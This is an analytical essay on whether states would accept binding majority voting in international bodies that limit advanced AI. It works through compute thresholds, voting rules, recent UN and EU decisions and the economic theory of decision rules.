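# Whether states will accept majority voting in international AI governance bodies

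## What would be put to a vote, and by what rule

Under majority voting, an international body can adopt a decision that some member states oppose. If the decision is legally binding, it binds those states too. Many international organisations decide at least some matters this way. Researchers have proposed new bodies to limit the development of advanced artificial intelligence, and each would need a decision rule, which sets how many votes, and whose, are needed to adopt a decision. No global body yet has binding power over AI, so we can only infer whether states would accept majority voting in one.

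Suppose thirty states have set up such a body. Its treaty requires international approval for any AI model whose training takes more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and some members propose lowering that threshold to 10²⁴. Twenty-four states vote in favour, five abstain and one votes against. The objector is a frontier state, meaning one whose companies or agencies can build the most capable AI systems (at present chiefly the United States and China). The other frontier state votes in favour. Is the threshold lowered, and if so, must the objector apply it to its own companies?

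The number in dispute measures training compute, the total calculation used to make a model. It is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps that specialised chips perform as they repeatedly adjust the model's internal values. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) calls training compute a key determinant of what a model can do. An AI threshold is the level of training compute, or of measured capability, at which an international duty or prohibition begins. Capability is closer to what worries people, but compute has a practical advantage. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) explains that a developer can estimate the number of operations before training, whereas nobody can confidently predict at that stage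 what a new system will be able to do.

Lowering the threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁴ FLOP would cover models of a size that developers already train. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴, so a new model on either scale would be covered only by the lower threshold. The thirty states would also have no agreed figure to consult. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, of which four name figures. Their thresholds for prohibiting training range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, a factor of a thousand. Three of the four also set a lower threshold for licensing or monitoring, and these vary just as widely, from 10²² to 10²⁵ FLOP.

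Members would probably also have to vote on the compute threshold more than once. The European Union's AI Act already attaches extra duties to general-purpose models trained above 10²⁵ FLOP, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) criticises that figure as static, since the compute behind frontier systems has doubled about every six months. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) expects thresholds to rise over time so that they catch only a few systems. Scher and colleagues, however, note that better algorithms and data make a model trained with the same compute more capable each year, which is a reason to set the threshold low and perhaps lower it later.

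A deployment limit, unlike a training limit, restricts the release or use of an AI system that already exists. States can limit training without limiting deployment. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) considers an agreement that caps training compute while systems at least as powerful as today's probably stay in unrestricted use. I expect a state to resist harder if it loses a vote on deployment than if it loses one on a training threshold, because it may have to withdraw a system its hospitals or army already rely on, rather than give up models it might have had.

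### When a vote binds a state

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) defines the basic terms. A treaty is a written agreement between states under international law. Ratification is an act by which a state establishes to other states that it consents to be bound. A party is a state that has given this consent and for which the treaty is in force. A frontier state that never ratifies the thirty-state treaty is not a party, so it can ignore the threshold whatever the others decide.

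A binding decision creates a legal duty for the members it covers, including those that voted against it, while a recommendation does not. If the thirty states were only recommending 10²⁴, the objector could vote no, lose, and carry on as before without breaking any law. So the fact that states have tolerated majority votes on recommendations is weak evidence that they would tolerate majority votes on binding limits.

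### The thirty-state dispute under each rule

Assume now that the decision would be binding. The same twenty-four votes produce different results under different rules.

| Decision rule | What adoption takes | Result with 24 for, 5 abstaining and 1 frontier state against |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | More than half of the votes | Passes and binds the objector |
| Qualified majority | A required share of votes above one half, here two thirds | Passes and binds the objector |
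| Unanimity | Every member in favour, or at least none against, as the treaty specifies | Fails |
| Consensus | No vote, and no formal objection from any member present | Fails |
| Veto for frontier states | Enough votes, and no vote against from a state with a veto | Fails |
| Weighted voting | Enough votes, where members hold different numbers of them | Depends on the weights and the required share |
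| Double majority | A majority by two counts, or in two groups at once | Depends on the second count or group |
| Majority with an opt-out | Enough votes, after which a member may use a legal right not to be bound | Passes, but need not bind the objector |

Unanimity, consensus and the veto all stop the proposal here, but they work differently. If the frontier state disliked the proposal but stayed silent, the proposal would be adopted under consensus. Under strict unanimity it would still fail, because the five abstaining states have not voted in favour. A veto is one member's power to stop a decision that has enough other support. Unanimity gives every member that power, but a treaty can also reserve it for a few, in which case a small state in the objector's place could not block the proposal.

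The effect of a qualified majority depends on whether the rule counts all members or only the votes cast. Two thirds of all thirty members is twenty votes. If ten states had abstained instead of five, leaving nineteen supporters and one objector, the proposal would have fallen one vote short under that rule but passed easily if only votes cast were counted. Counting all members also makes eleven states a blocking minority, just enough to stop a decision. The objector and the five abstainers make six, so the objector would have to persuade five supporters not to vote yes.

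Weighted voting can give the objector a veto even if the treaty doesn't explicitly grant one. Suppose the treaty distributes 100 votes according to each state's stock of AI chips, and the objector holds 40, the twenty-four supporters 55 and the abstainers 5. The proposal passes if it needs more than half of the votes, but if it needs two thirds, the objector can block it alone. A double majority, which requires a majority in each of two groups, is just as sensitive to its design. If the second group consists of the five states with the most computing power and four of them are in favour, the proposal passes. If the second group is the two frontier states and they split, the proposal fails, so each of them has a veto in practice.

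The opt-out gives perhaps the oddest result. The body lowers the threshold, but the new figure may apply everywhere except in one of the two countries where it matters most.

### Four kinds of decision

Organisations seldom use one of these rules for everything. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026) reports that in the decades after the Second World War about 45% of intergovernmental organisations used majority voting, 35% unanimity and 20% weighted voting, but warns that these figures oversimplify, because the rule often changes with the issue. It finds that the strictest rules usually cover security, money and amendments. The paper describes itself as a rough note, and much of its information came from conversations with language models.

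Four kinds of AI decision need to be considered separately: setting a threshold, applying it to one model, punishing a breach, and amending the treaty. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which has 193 parties, is a useful guide because it sets different rules for decisions like these in a single text. Its members meet in a Conference with one vote each. Under *Article VIII*, the Conference first seeks consensus on matters of substance. If that fails, the chairman defers the vote for 24 hours and keeps seeking consensus. After that, two thirds of the members present and voting can decide.

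In the Chemical Weapons Convention, the nearest equivalent to setting an AI threshold is changing the list of controlled chemicals. Under Article XV, a change recommended by the Executive Council, a smaller elected body, takes effect if no party objects within 90 days. If a party objects, the Conference can still adopt the change by a two-thirds vote, and it then enters into force for all parties. States first changed the list in 2019, when, according to China Daily, they adopted one proposal from Canada, the Netherlands and the United States and another from Russia.

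A frontier state might accept a similar procedure for compute, because the threshold would also bind its rival and would soon stop being useful if nobody could update it. But the state also has a good reason to refuse. Most of the other twenty-nine states have no company training anywhere near 10²⁴ FLOP, so they would be voting on a burden that falls almost entirely on others.

*Applying the threshold to one model.* The stakes are smaller here because the decision concerns one training run and the standard already exists. But the decision singles out a company and requires disclosure. The draft by Scher and colleagues would require states to give access to all the training code and data for any run above 10²² FLOP. Inspectors from both the United States and China must then approve the run in writing, so each country has a veto. A state that would let thirty members vote on a general threshold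 may well object to letting them vote on its leading company's next product, particularly when some of those members host competitors.

Unanimity works badly for punishing a breach because the accused state has a vote. Governments that expect to keep the rules therefore have more reason to want majority voting on punishment than on anything else, while those that expect to be accused have more reason to refuse it. Parties to the chemical weapons treaty have used majority votes for this purpose. In 2018 they voted 82 to 24 to let the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) identify who was responsible for chemical attacks, with Syria opposed and Russia and Iran obstructing (Al-Bab, *Ban on chemical weapons is reinforced by today's crucial vote*, 2018). In April 2021 they went further and voted to sanction Syria (The Trench, *Sanctioning Syria*, 2021). These votes show that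 a majority can act against a member's will on a security matter, but Syria is not a great power, and a case against the United States or China would be a much harder test.

*Amending the treaty.* An amendment changes the terms a state consented to, and it could change the voting rule itself. In the chemical treaty, a single negative vote defeats an amendment. *Article XIV* of the draft AI treaty published by If Anyone Builds It copies the chemical treaty's division between technical changes and amendments. A majority of its fifteen-member council could change technical definitions, but every party would have to accept an amendment.

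I expect the fiercest argument to be over what counts as a technical change and what counts as an amendment. Lowering the approval threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁴ looks like an adjustment, but lowering it to 10¹⁸ would put a vast amount of ordinary computing under international licence, and a state could fairly say that it never agreed to such a treaty. Somebody has to decide which kind of change a proposal is, and in the chemical treaty the Conference can do so by a two-thirds vote. A frontier state that accepts majority voting only on technical matters would want to know who makes that decision.

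### Three senses of acceptance

For a state, accepting majority voting can mean ratifying a treaty that provides for it, letting the body actually hold votes, or complying after losing one. People conflate these meanings, and the evidence for them differs a good deal.

All parties to the chemical treaty have agreed to a text under which a two-thirds majority can outvote them. But according to OPCW's *Executive Council*, that council has generally followed the principle of consensus despite its two-thirds rule for matters of substance. The votes of 2018 and 2021 show that the Conference will vote when it has to, but counting treaties with majority clauses would still badly overstate how often states are outvoted.

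In the thirty-state dispute, the objector could reject majority voting at any of the three points. It might never ratify, and Scher and colleagues think no AI agreement is viable without both the United States and China. It might ratify but press the chair every year not to call a vote without consensus. Or it might lose the vote and not implement the decision, leaving its companies free to train models between 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP without approval. In Finke's scenario, where states have no technical means of halting each other's AI development, they comply mainly to protect their reputations, and they are more likely to violate an agreement that leaves them too little sovereignty.

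A working limit on AI needs all three from the frontier states, so whether states will accept majority voting has to be judged on all three. Compliance records need particular care because the governments most likely to defy a majority may never have joined. A high rate of compliance among members could partly reflect who stayed out.

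## Advisory and binding votes on AI so far

Governments have voted on AI at the United Nations several times, and in 2026 they outvoted the United States twice. Neither vote obliged the United States to do anything. Binding decisions on AI are much rarer. The European Union has the clearest procedure for making them by majority, but none of its members is a frontier state.

### The UN scientific panel

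In August 2025 the UN General Assembly, where each of the 193 member states has one vote, agreed to set up a panel of 40 experts to assess the risks, opportunities and impact of AI. The same resolution created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments discuss policy. According to the UN press release *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, Denmark's representative welcomed the consensus on behalf of the European Union. Iraq's delegate, speaking for the developing countries of the Group of 77 and for China, said these countries had shown "considerable flexibility" and wanted a real part in shaping AI governance.

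The United States did not force a vote, although it was willing to lose one. At the same meeting, it cast the only vote against a text on cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics. The text passed 114 to 1.

The Assembly had kept the stakes low by asking the panel, in its resolution, for a yearly report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" and by leaving out military AI. The panel might tell governments what models trained with 10²⁴ operations tend to be able to do, but it cannot set a threshold at that level or any other.

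The consensus did not last. Six months later, in February 2026, the UN General Assembly voted on the 40 panel members proposed by Secretary-General António Guterres. They were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates after a review by three UN bodies. The news agency AP reported 117 votes in favour and two against, from the United States and Paraguay. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, Ukraine because it objected to a Russian member of the panel. Russia, China, and American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour.

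Lauren Lovelace, a counsellor at the US mission, called the panel "a significant overreach of the U.N.'s mandate and competence". She said the United States would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence, and complained that the selection of members had not been transparent. A more open selection process could address the complaint about transparency, but no change of process could address the objection to authoritarian influence while China and Russia have votes. A body that limits AI development would be of little use without China.

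Donald Trump was president on both occasions, so a change of government does not explain why the United States accepted the panel's creation and then opposed its membership. The United States had already made its general position clear in September 2025, when Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that his government rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. Perhaps the founding text seemed too weak to be worth opposing until there was a list of members. The episode is one reason not to read too much into a state's consent to a founding text, even for a body with no power.

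The panel went ahead without American support, though two American experts sit on it. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) reports that the panel's first findings, published on 1 July, cover seven areas, from the science of AI to human rights and security. The panel warned that it may be too late to act on a risk by the time the evidence is clear. Its co-chair Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist, added that science cannot currently guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm as its capabilities grow.

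Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that the panel could give governments a shared body of evidence if it balances scientific independence with political legitimacy. He points to climate change and biodiversity, where scientific assessments have helped bring about collective action. This is probably the best argument for taking advisory bodies seriously. If thirty states ever have to choose between 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP, they will argue less if they already agree on the evidence, though they will still need a decision rule.

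### The split of November 2026

The next vote, in late November 2026, was much closer. The Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic matters and includes every member state, approved a Russian draft resolution on AI. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which draws on the UN's press release, gives the result as 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions. Russian media put the abstentions at 42, which does not affect the outcome because the committee counts only votes for and against.

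According to its title, which 72news.ru reported in *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026), the draft supports the work of the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue. Its 13 points affirm the UN's central role in discussing AI and call for the protection of human rights throughout the life of an AI system. They also oppose the monopolisation of AI by a small group of countries and corporations and call for wider access for developing countries, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik in *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026). The draft does not cover military uses.

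Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, told Sputnik that the draft had attracted countries that wanted a digital future "without being dictated to by a handful of states and corporations". He accused Western governments of using pretexts to delay important decisions. China, India and Brazil voted in favour. Cuba argued that developing countries needed a meaningful role in creating AI and setting its rules.

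EconoTimes summarises the opponents' reasons. The United States said that the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, objected that it departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before the real discussions there had begun. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural. The United Kingdom said the vote showed that the draft lacked consensus.

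European governments had backed the panel in February. In November they opposed a Russian text that, in their view, reopened an agreed process, so the 57 votes against were not all rejections of UN involvement in AI.

Some of the other votes were qualified too. Mexico voted yes but asked members to respect the mandates the Assembly had already given the panel and the Dialogue. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to participate meaningfully in the second Dialogue. Zambia's objection has little to do with sovereignty, but it would matter in any body with one vote per state, because a vote is less useful to a government that cannot afford to send experts.

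After the committee's decision, the full Assembly was due to consider the draft in December. The same states sit in both bodies, so a plenary vote normally confirms what a committee has approved.

### What the margins would mean under other rules

The UN's First Committee, which handles disarmament, divided over AI before the Second Committee did. In 2024 it approved a text on military AI by 165 votes to 2, with Russia and North Korea against. The text encouraged states to address the risks and to help developing countries voluntarily, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*.

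| Vote | For | Against | Abstained | Share of votes for and against | Share of all 193 members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military AI, First Committee, 2024 | 165 | 2 | 6 | 99% | 85% |
| Members of the scientific panel, February 2026 | 117 | 2 | 2 | 98% | 61% |
| Russian draft on AI, Second Committee, November 2026 | 79 | 57 | 47 | 58% | 41% |

Each vote required only a simple majority of the votes cast. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's two-thirds rule, the Russian draft in the Second Committee would have needed 91 of the 136 votes cast for or against, and would have fallen 12 short. Even the lopsided February vote would have failed under a rule requiring two thirds of all members, because 72 states did not take part.

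The November vote is more useful to study for a body with binding powers. A qualified majority rule counted by states would have blocked the measure, but only because the European Union and other Western governments voted with the United States. In February those governments voted against the United States, and no ordinary qualified majority of the votes cast would have protected a minority of two.

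As an alternative, Lovelace said that the United States would support "like-minded nations working together" on AI in line with their shared values. A group of American allies would exclude the authoritarian governments that worried her, but it would also have outvoted the United States if it had voted on the panel's membership in February.

### Why a vote on advice proves so little

Under the UN Charter, the General Assembly can bind its members on some internal matters, chiefly the UN budget, but its resolutions on how states should govern AI are only recommendations.

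These votes show that governments are willing to outvote others on AI, including the most powerful country in the field, rather than wait for consensus. They are somewhat weaker evidence than they appear, because recorded votes were routine in the Second Committee, which decided 12 of the 13 texts it approved that way. Governments use such votes to make a point when little depends on the result. The United States, for example, said it could not support one of the texts, on sand and dust storms, because it referred to meetings hosted in Tehran.

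Evidence that states will accept being bound by a majority would have to come from states that lost a vote or could foresee losing one. Most of the 79 governments that backed the Russian draft have no company close to the AI frontier. They were asking for wider access to a technology that others control, so their votes do not show whether they would let a majority restrict something of their own.

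In 2024 Russia and North Korea voted against the military text, while Belarus and Nicaragua abstained. Two years later those four countries and Burkina Faso sponsored a draft that affirmed the UN's central role in AI but excluded military uses. According to 72news.ru, Russia's ambassador to the UN has said he sees no reason for additional restrictions on military AI. Russia seems content with majority decisions on AI where it expects to win them, but wants its own weapons exempt. Three votes are limited evidence, but other states probably make the same calculation.

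The United States was almost alone in opposing a panel of experts, which would be odd if advisory votes had no consequences. American officials may fear that a report will become a standard, and later a treaty. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) already suggests using the panel's work as a "scientific compass" for the next round of talks. This kind of influence is real, but it depends on persuading governments, and a government that remains unpersuaded can still refuse.

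### The two frontier states on international authority

The United States and China set out opposite views at the Security Council in September 2026. The Russian technology site CNews, in *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026), reports that the American representative firmly opposed global governance of AI development and shifting responsibility to international organisations. China's representative called for restrictions and close cooperation for safety. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, said that the opposing position would help some major powers preserve their technological superiority through monopoly and "digital hegemony". Trump told the UN that the United States was far ahead of China and everyone else in AI and intended to stay there.

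This suggests that China is the frontier state more likely to accept majority voting, but its support for the UN's role is weak evidence of how it would respond to a vote against its own AI companies. A government can want international restrictions without wanting a majority to set them. If Trump is right about who is ahead, restrictions would also hurt China less than the United States, because they would hold back the leader. And China was in the majority in both of the 2026 votes.

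The American statements are more informative, because the United States was the state being outvoted. US officials rejected international authority over AI as such, so their objection would apply to a body that decided by unanimity as well as to one that decided by majority. A veto might therefore not be enough to persuade this administration to join a body with power over AI. But the officials were talking about UN bodies in which the United States had no special protection, and governments often take a harder line in a public debate than in a negotiation where they can get something in return. The administration might, above all, want a matching limit on China.

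### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union. Its *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law* opened for signature in September 2024, and the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union signed on the first day. The convention binds only those that ratify it, and they must assess and reduce the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

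The convention goes further than anything the General Assembly has adopted, but it gives no international body the power to limit AI. Each party assesses for itself under Article 16 whether some uses of AI call for a moratorium or a ban, and under Article 3 it need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests. A government can therefore accept the whole convention without letting other governments decide what its companies build.

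The convention's Conference of the Parties, in which every party has a seat, has mostly advisory functions. Under Article 23, the parties are to meet periodically to discuss how the convention is working, exchange information, consider amendments and help to settle disputes. They can make recommendations on how to interpret and apply the convention, but the article doesn't set a voting rule for these. The Conference adopts its own rules of procedure by consensus, so one party could keep majority voting out of them by formally objecting.

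One of the Conference's powers has some force. The Conference may restrict the participation of a party that has lost its Council of Europe membership for seriously violating the organisation's principles. Russia lost its membership in 2022, so this situation could plausibly arise. But the sanction only limits a state's part in the meetings and does not restrict its AI industry.

The amendment process under Article 28 is slow. A party, the Conference, or the Committee of Ministers can propose an amendment, and the Conference gives the Committee its opinion on any proposal it did not make itself. The Committee, in which the Council of Europe's member governments sit, may then approve the amendment and send it to the parties. It enters into force thirty days after every party has notified its acceptance.

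A single government could keep a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP out of the convention for every party, either by refusing or simply by not replying. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's procedure for its list of chemicals, by contrast, a change passes if no party objects. This difference matters a great deal for a threshold that needs regular updating.

China did not help negotiate the convention. A state in its position can join only by invitation after the convention enters into force, and Article 31 requires all existing parties to consent to the invitation. The treaty therefore gives existing parties firm control over who joins, as well as over their own obligations.

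### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has promoted its own organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). On 16 July 2026, 29 states including China and Russia signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish it. The number of signatories later rose to 38, according to *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ*, on the Russian business site Klerk.ru. On 6 November the Standing Committee of China's National People's Congress voted to ratify the agreement, as reported in Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). China was the first of the 38 founding members to approve it, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). Russia's government followed with a decree that took effect on 26 November.

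This appears to be the strongest evidence that a frontier state will join a treaty-based international AI body with real members, but the body's purposes are modest. Klerk.ru lists sharing experience and technology, coordinating national strategies, running joint research and education projects, and bringing AI into industry and medicine. EconoTimes describes a focus on practical partnerships and building capacity in the Global South. Tatar-inform's *Кабмин РФ принял соглашение о создании всемирной организации по ИИ* adds the promotion of safe, ethical and trustworthy AI.

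Klerk.ru also reports that Russia's foreign ministry has published the agreement, so any voting rules in it can be checked. Majority decisions on research grants, training courses or the organisation's work programme would mean little. To count as evidence on AI limits, the agreement would have to let a majority bind an outvoted state on a subject such as training compute or deployment. The stated purposes do not require such a power.

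The organisation's membership is a further difficulty. China proposed the organisation and hosts its headquarters, and the other members chose to join a Chinese initiative, so China would presumably lose few important votes there. The United States is unlikely to join, because it has refused to cede authority to bodies open to authoritarian influence. Each frontier state may therefore come to favour bodies in which it expects to be in the majority, and a threshold that covered only one of them would give the other a reason to race ahead.

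### A threshold that can change over a government's objection

The European Union's *AI Act* (2024) is the clearest evidence that states accept majority votes on binding rules as well as on advice. Under Article 51, the law presumes that a general-purpose AI model has high-impact capabilities, and therefore poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The model's developer must evaluate it, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can impose fines.

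The Commission can also change the number. It does so by a delegated act, a legal measure that the EU's legislators have authorised the Commission to adopt within limits they set. For the AI threshold, Article 97 of the Act and the EU's founding treaties lay down these steps:

1. The Commission drafts the change and consults experts chosen by each member state. Their advice does not bind it.
2. The Commission adopts the act and immediately notifies the European Parliament and the Council, where the member governments sit.
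3. Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three.
4. Parliament can stop the act by a majority of all its members, and the Council can stop it by a qualified majority of governments. If neither objects, the new threshold enters into force.

Suppose the Commission lowers the threshold to 10²⁴ FLOP and one government thinks this will hurt a promising company at home. Its expert can argue against the change at the first step. After that, the government needs either a majority in Parliament or a qualified majority in the Council to block it. Fourteen of the 27 governments would not be enough in the Council, although they would be a majority of the member states. The opponents therefore have to collect the votes, whereas under most of the rules in the thirty-state dispute the supporters of a lower threshold had to.

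Member governments had some idea of what was at stake when they accepted this arrangement. France, Germany and Italy had argued during the negotiations for lighter rules on general-purpose models, but the ambassadors of all 27 member states backed the final text in February 2024. Their unanimous support does not necessarily mean that every government favored the text, since governments that know a majority can adopt a law without them have a reason to bargain for what they can get and then vote yes.

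They also kept some safeguards. The power to adopt these delegated acts runs for five years from August 2024 and then renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects, and either can revoke it at any time. A delegated act can change only non-essential parts of a law. A government that thinks the Commission has gone too far can ask the EU's Court of Justice to annul the act, so the Court can settle whether a change of threshold is really a technical adjustment.

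The EU example shows that states can agree in advance to a binding AI threshold that can later be changed without each state's consent. But these states already belonged to a union with its own court and decades of common law-making, and they had accepted its general system of majority voting long before anyone proposed an AI law. It would be harder to get the same consent from states setting up a new global body.

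The *AI Act* also imposes a lighter burden, adding duties for models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, whereas the draft treaties would require international permission for the training or prohibit it. The Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Because the most capable models come mainly from American and Chinese companies, European governments were largely regulating other countries' firms. France had a domestic developer to protect, but it did not have to give up a lead over a military rival.

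American companies must already follow the EU threshold if they offer their models on the European market, although the United States has no vote on it. An international body would at least give Washington a say, but while a company can avoid the European rules by staying out of the European market, a treaty limit on training would apply to it at home. The United States could easily see a vote it might lose on a treaty limit as worse than having no vote on the EU threshold.

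## The cost of delay and the risk of being outvoted

A state choosing a decision rule has to weigh the risk that a strict rule will block action it wants against the risk that a lax one will allow action it opposes. The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock gave the standard account of this trade-off in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), a study of what constitution rational citizens would choose. Later writers have applied their account to states.

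### Two costs

In their chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, Buchanan and Tullock rank decision rules by the number of people who must agree before a group can act, and consider two costs of each rule to a single member. External costs are the harm the member expects from other people's decisions. They are highest when any one person can act for the whole group. They fall as more people must agree and reach zero under unanimity, because each member can stop a harmful decision. Decision-making costs are the time and effort of reaching agreement, and they rise with the number who must agree. The best rule for the member minimises the sum of the two costs.

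Decision-making costs rise most steeply near unanimity. Under a two-thirds rule, if one member demands too much, supporters can seek another member's vote instead. Under unanimity they cannot replace anyone, so every member can hold out for most of the gain. Buchanan and Tullock also include the agreements a group never reaches in these costs, and they think the total might approach infinity in a large group.

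The next chapter, *The Rule of Unanimity*, points out that a rational person would always choose unanimity if reaching agreement took no time or effort. *The Costs of Decision-Making* adds that a group concerned only with saving time and effort would do best under a dictator. Simple majority has no special place in the theory, since there is no reason to expect either cost to change abruptly at half of the votes.

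The best voting rule also depends on the subject. Buchanan and Tullock expect people to insist on near-unanimity where a decision could take away their property or basic rights, and perhaps to prefer no collective action at all if they can't get it. They expect people to accept smaller majorities for general rules than for measures that single someone out. That supports requiring a smaller majority to set a compute threshold than to decide on one company's training run, although a threshold that only two countries' companies ever reach singles out those countries in practice.

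### Thirty votes

Suppose an AI governance body has thirty member states, and each independently supports a proposal with probability 0.95. Under a unanimity rule, the proposal passes with probability 0.95³⁰, or about 21%. Under a two-thirds rule, it fails only if at least eleven states refuse, which would happen about once in nine million proposals.

| Votes needed out of 30 | Chance that the proposal passes | Chance that a given state is outvoted |
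|---|---|---|
| 30 | 21% | 0% |
| 29 | 55% | 1.1% |
| 28 | 81% | 2.9% |
| 27 | 94% | 4.1% |
| 20 | Almost 100% | 5.0% |

Most of the gain comes from the first few steps away from unanimity. Letting the body overrule a lone objector more than doubles the chance of adoption.

Whether that step is worth taking depends on how much being outvoted would harm a state. Requiring 29 votes instead of 30 changes the result only when exactly one state objects. If every state is equally likely to be the objector, a given state in that case has a 1 in 30 chance of being outvoted and a 29 in 30 chance of getting a decision it wants. It should therefore prefer unanimity only if being outvoted would harm it more than 29 times as much as missing a decision it wanted. By the same reasoning, a two-thirds majority is about right if being outvoted is twice as harmful, and a simple majority if the two are equally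 harmful. Accounting for the time and effort of bargaining would favour a smaller majority in each case.

### Blocs, payments and bluffs

States don't vote independently. Suppose the thirty states form three blocs of ten, and each bloc votes as one, with a 0.95 chance of support. Unanimity now succeeds about 86% of the time instead of 21%, while a two-thirds majority fails about once in 140 proposals. The original example therefore underestimates how often unanimity succeeds when states share interests, and overestimates it when their interests conflict. For example, if a lower threshold would slow one frontier state and help the other to catch up, one of them will nearly always object.

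An objector may also agree in return for compensation. Suppose a lower threshold would bring a gain of 10 units to each of 29 states and a loss of 50 to the thirtieth. The supporters would gain 290 in total, so they could offer the objector 100 units' worth of money, chips or access to AI models, and every state would be better off. Unanimity forces the supporters to make some such offer, whereas a majority can impose the loss without one. If the objector stood to lose 400, the supporters' gains would be too small to compensate it, and the thirty states as a whole would be better off if the proposal failed, but it would still pass by 29 to 1 under majority voting.

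However, the supporters can't see how much the objector would actually lose. A state that would lose 50 can claim to lose 250, and a state that would lose nothing can object in the hope of a payment. Buchanan and Tullock observe that under unanimity, members gain more the more stubborn they are and the more unreasonable they seem. If several states try this at once, their demands may exceed the whole 290, and the supporters will give up. A majority rule makes bluffing less profitable because the supporters can usually do without any one vote.

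Posner and Sykes (2014), in *Voting Rules in International Organizations*, propose quadratic voting as a theoretical way around the problem. Members buy votes, and each additional vote costs more than the last, so a state has to pay to register a strong objection. They concede that the system may be too new or unusual for anyone to adopt soon.

### States that know which side they will be on

Posner and Sykes attribute the defects of existing voting rules more to the difficulty of designing any system that allows efficient decisions and also protects members' legitimate interests than to the great powers. As Forethought summarises their argument, requiring a larger majority raises decision costs but lowers "exploitation costs", which fall on outvoted states.

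Posner and Sykes then consider how members differ in what they gain or lose from collective decisions and in how much they value the future. They predict that similar states will accept smaller majorities, presumably because a decision that suits most of them will usually suit the rest. They predict the same of patient states, which can tolerate a defeat now if they expect to win later. They think richer states tend to be more patient, so organisations with only rich members should require smaller majorities. But according to Forethought's list, the OECD, whose members are developed countries, and NATO both decide by unanimity.

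A global AI body would have very different members. Most of the thirty states would lose little from a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, while a frontier state could lose its lead. Buchanan and Tullock warn that their theory assumes people cannot predict whether they will usually win or lose. They say that a dominant group acting on economic motives would never rationally choose rules that gave everyone else an equal say.

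The frontier states already know who they are, so one of them might expect to be the objector in half the cases where only one state objects, instead of one in thirty. It should then prefer a threshold of 30 votes, which keeps its veto, to one of 29 if being outvoted would harm it even slightly more than missing a decision it wanted. A frontier state that expected its rival to overtake it would have more reason to accept majority voting, since the majority might later restrain the rival.

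The political scientists Barbara Koremenos, Charles Lipson and Duncan Snidal (2001) treat voting as a feature that states design deliberately, along with an organisation's membership, scope, centralisation and flexibility. According to Forethought, they attribute differences between organisations to conflicts over who gains, enforcement problems, the number of actors and uncertainty. All four are severe in AI. According to *Balancing design objectives* (Blake and Payton, 2015), Koremenos and her colleagues also argue that states whose contributions matter most will not accept the same voting power as everyone else.

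The founding of the International Bauxite Association, a group of countries producing aluminium ore, supports that argument. Australia was the only developed country among the founders and would probably have been in a minority under majority voting. Blake and Payton recount that Australia asked for unanimity and the other founders agreed, to make sure Australia joined. States that wanted the United States or China in an AI body would be in much the same position as Australia's partners.

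### What states have chosen

Blake and Payton collected the voting rules of 266 intergovernmental organisations founded between 1944 and 2005, about 80% of those they identified. Each organisation had at least three member states, a permanent secretariat and regular plenary meetings. For each one, they recorded the rule its founders chose for ordinary substantive decisions in its highest body and classed it as unanimity, weighted or majoritarian. The majoritarian group includes every rule with equal votes and no veto, whether it requires a simple majority or two-thirds.

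Forethought's rough shares for each rule come from this dataset. *Insuring the weak*, by Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans, uses a slightly extended version with 264 organisations, 46% of them majoritarian. The International Criminal Court and the International Whaling Commission are in the majoritarian group, while the Association of Southeast Asian Nations requires unanimity.

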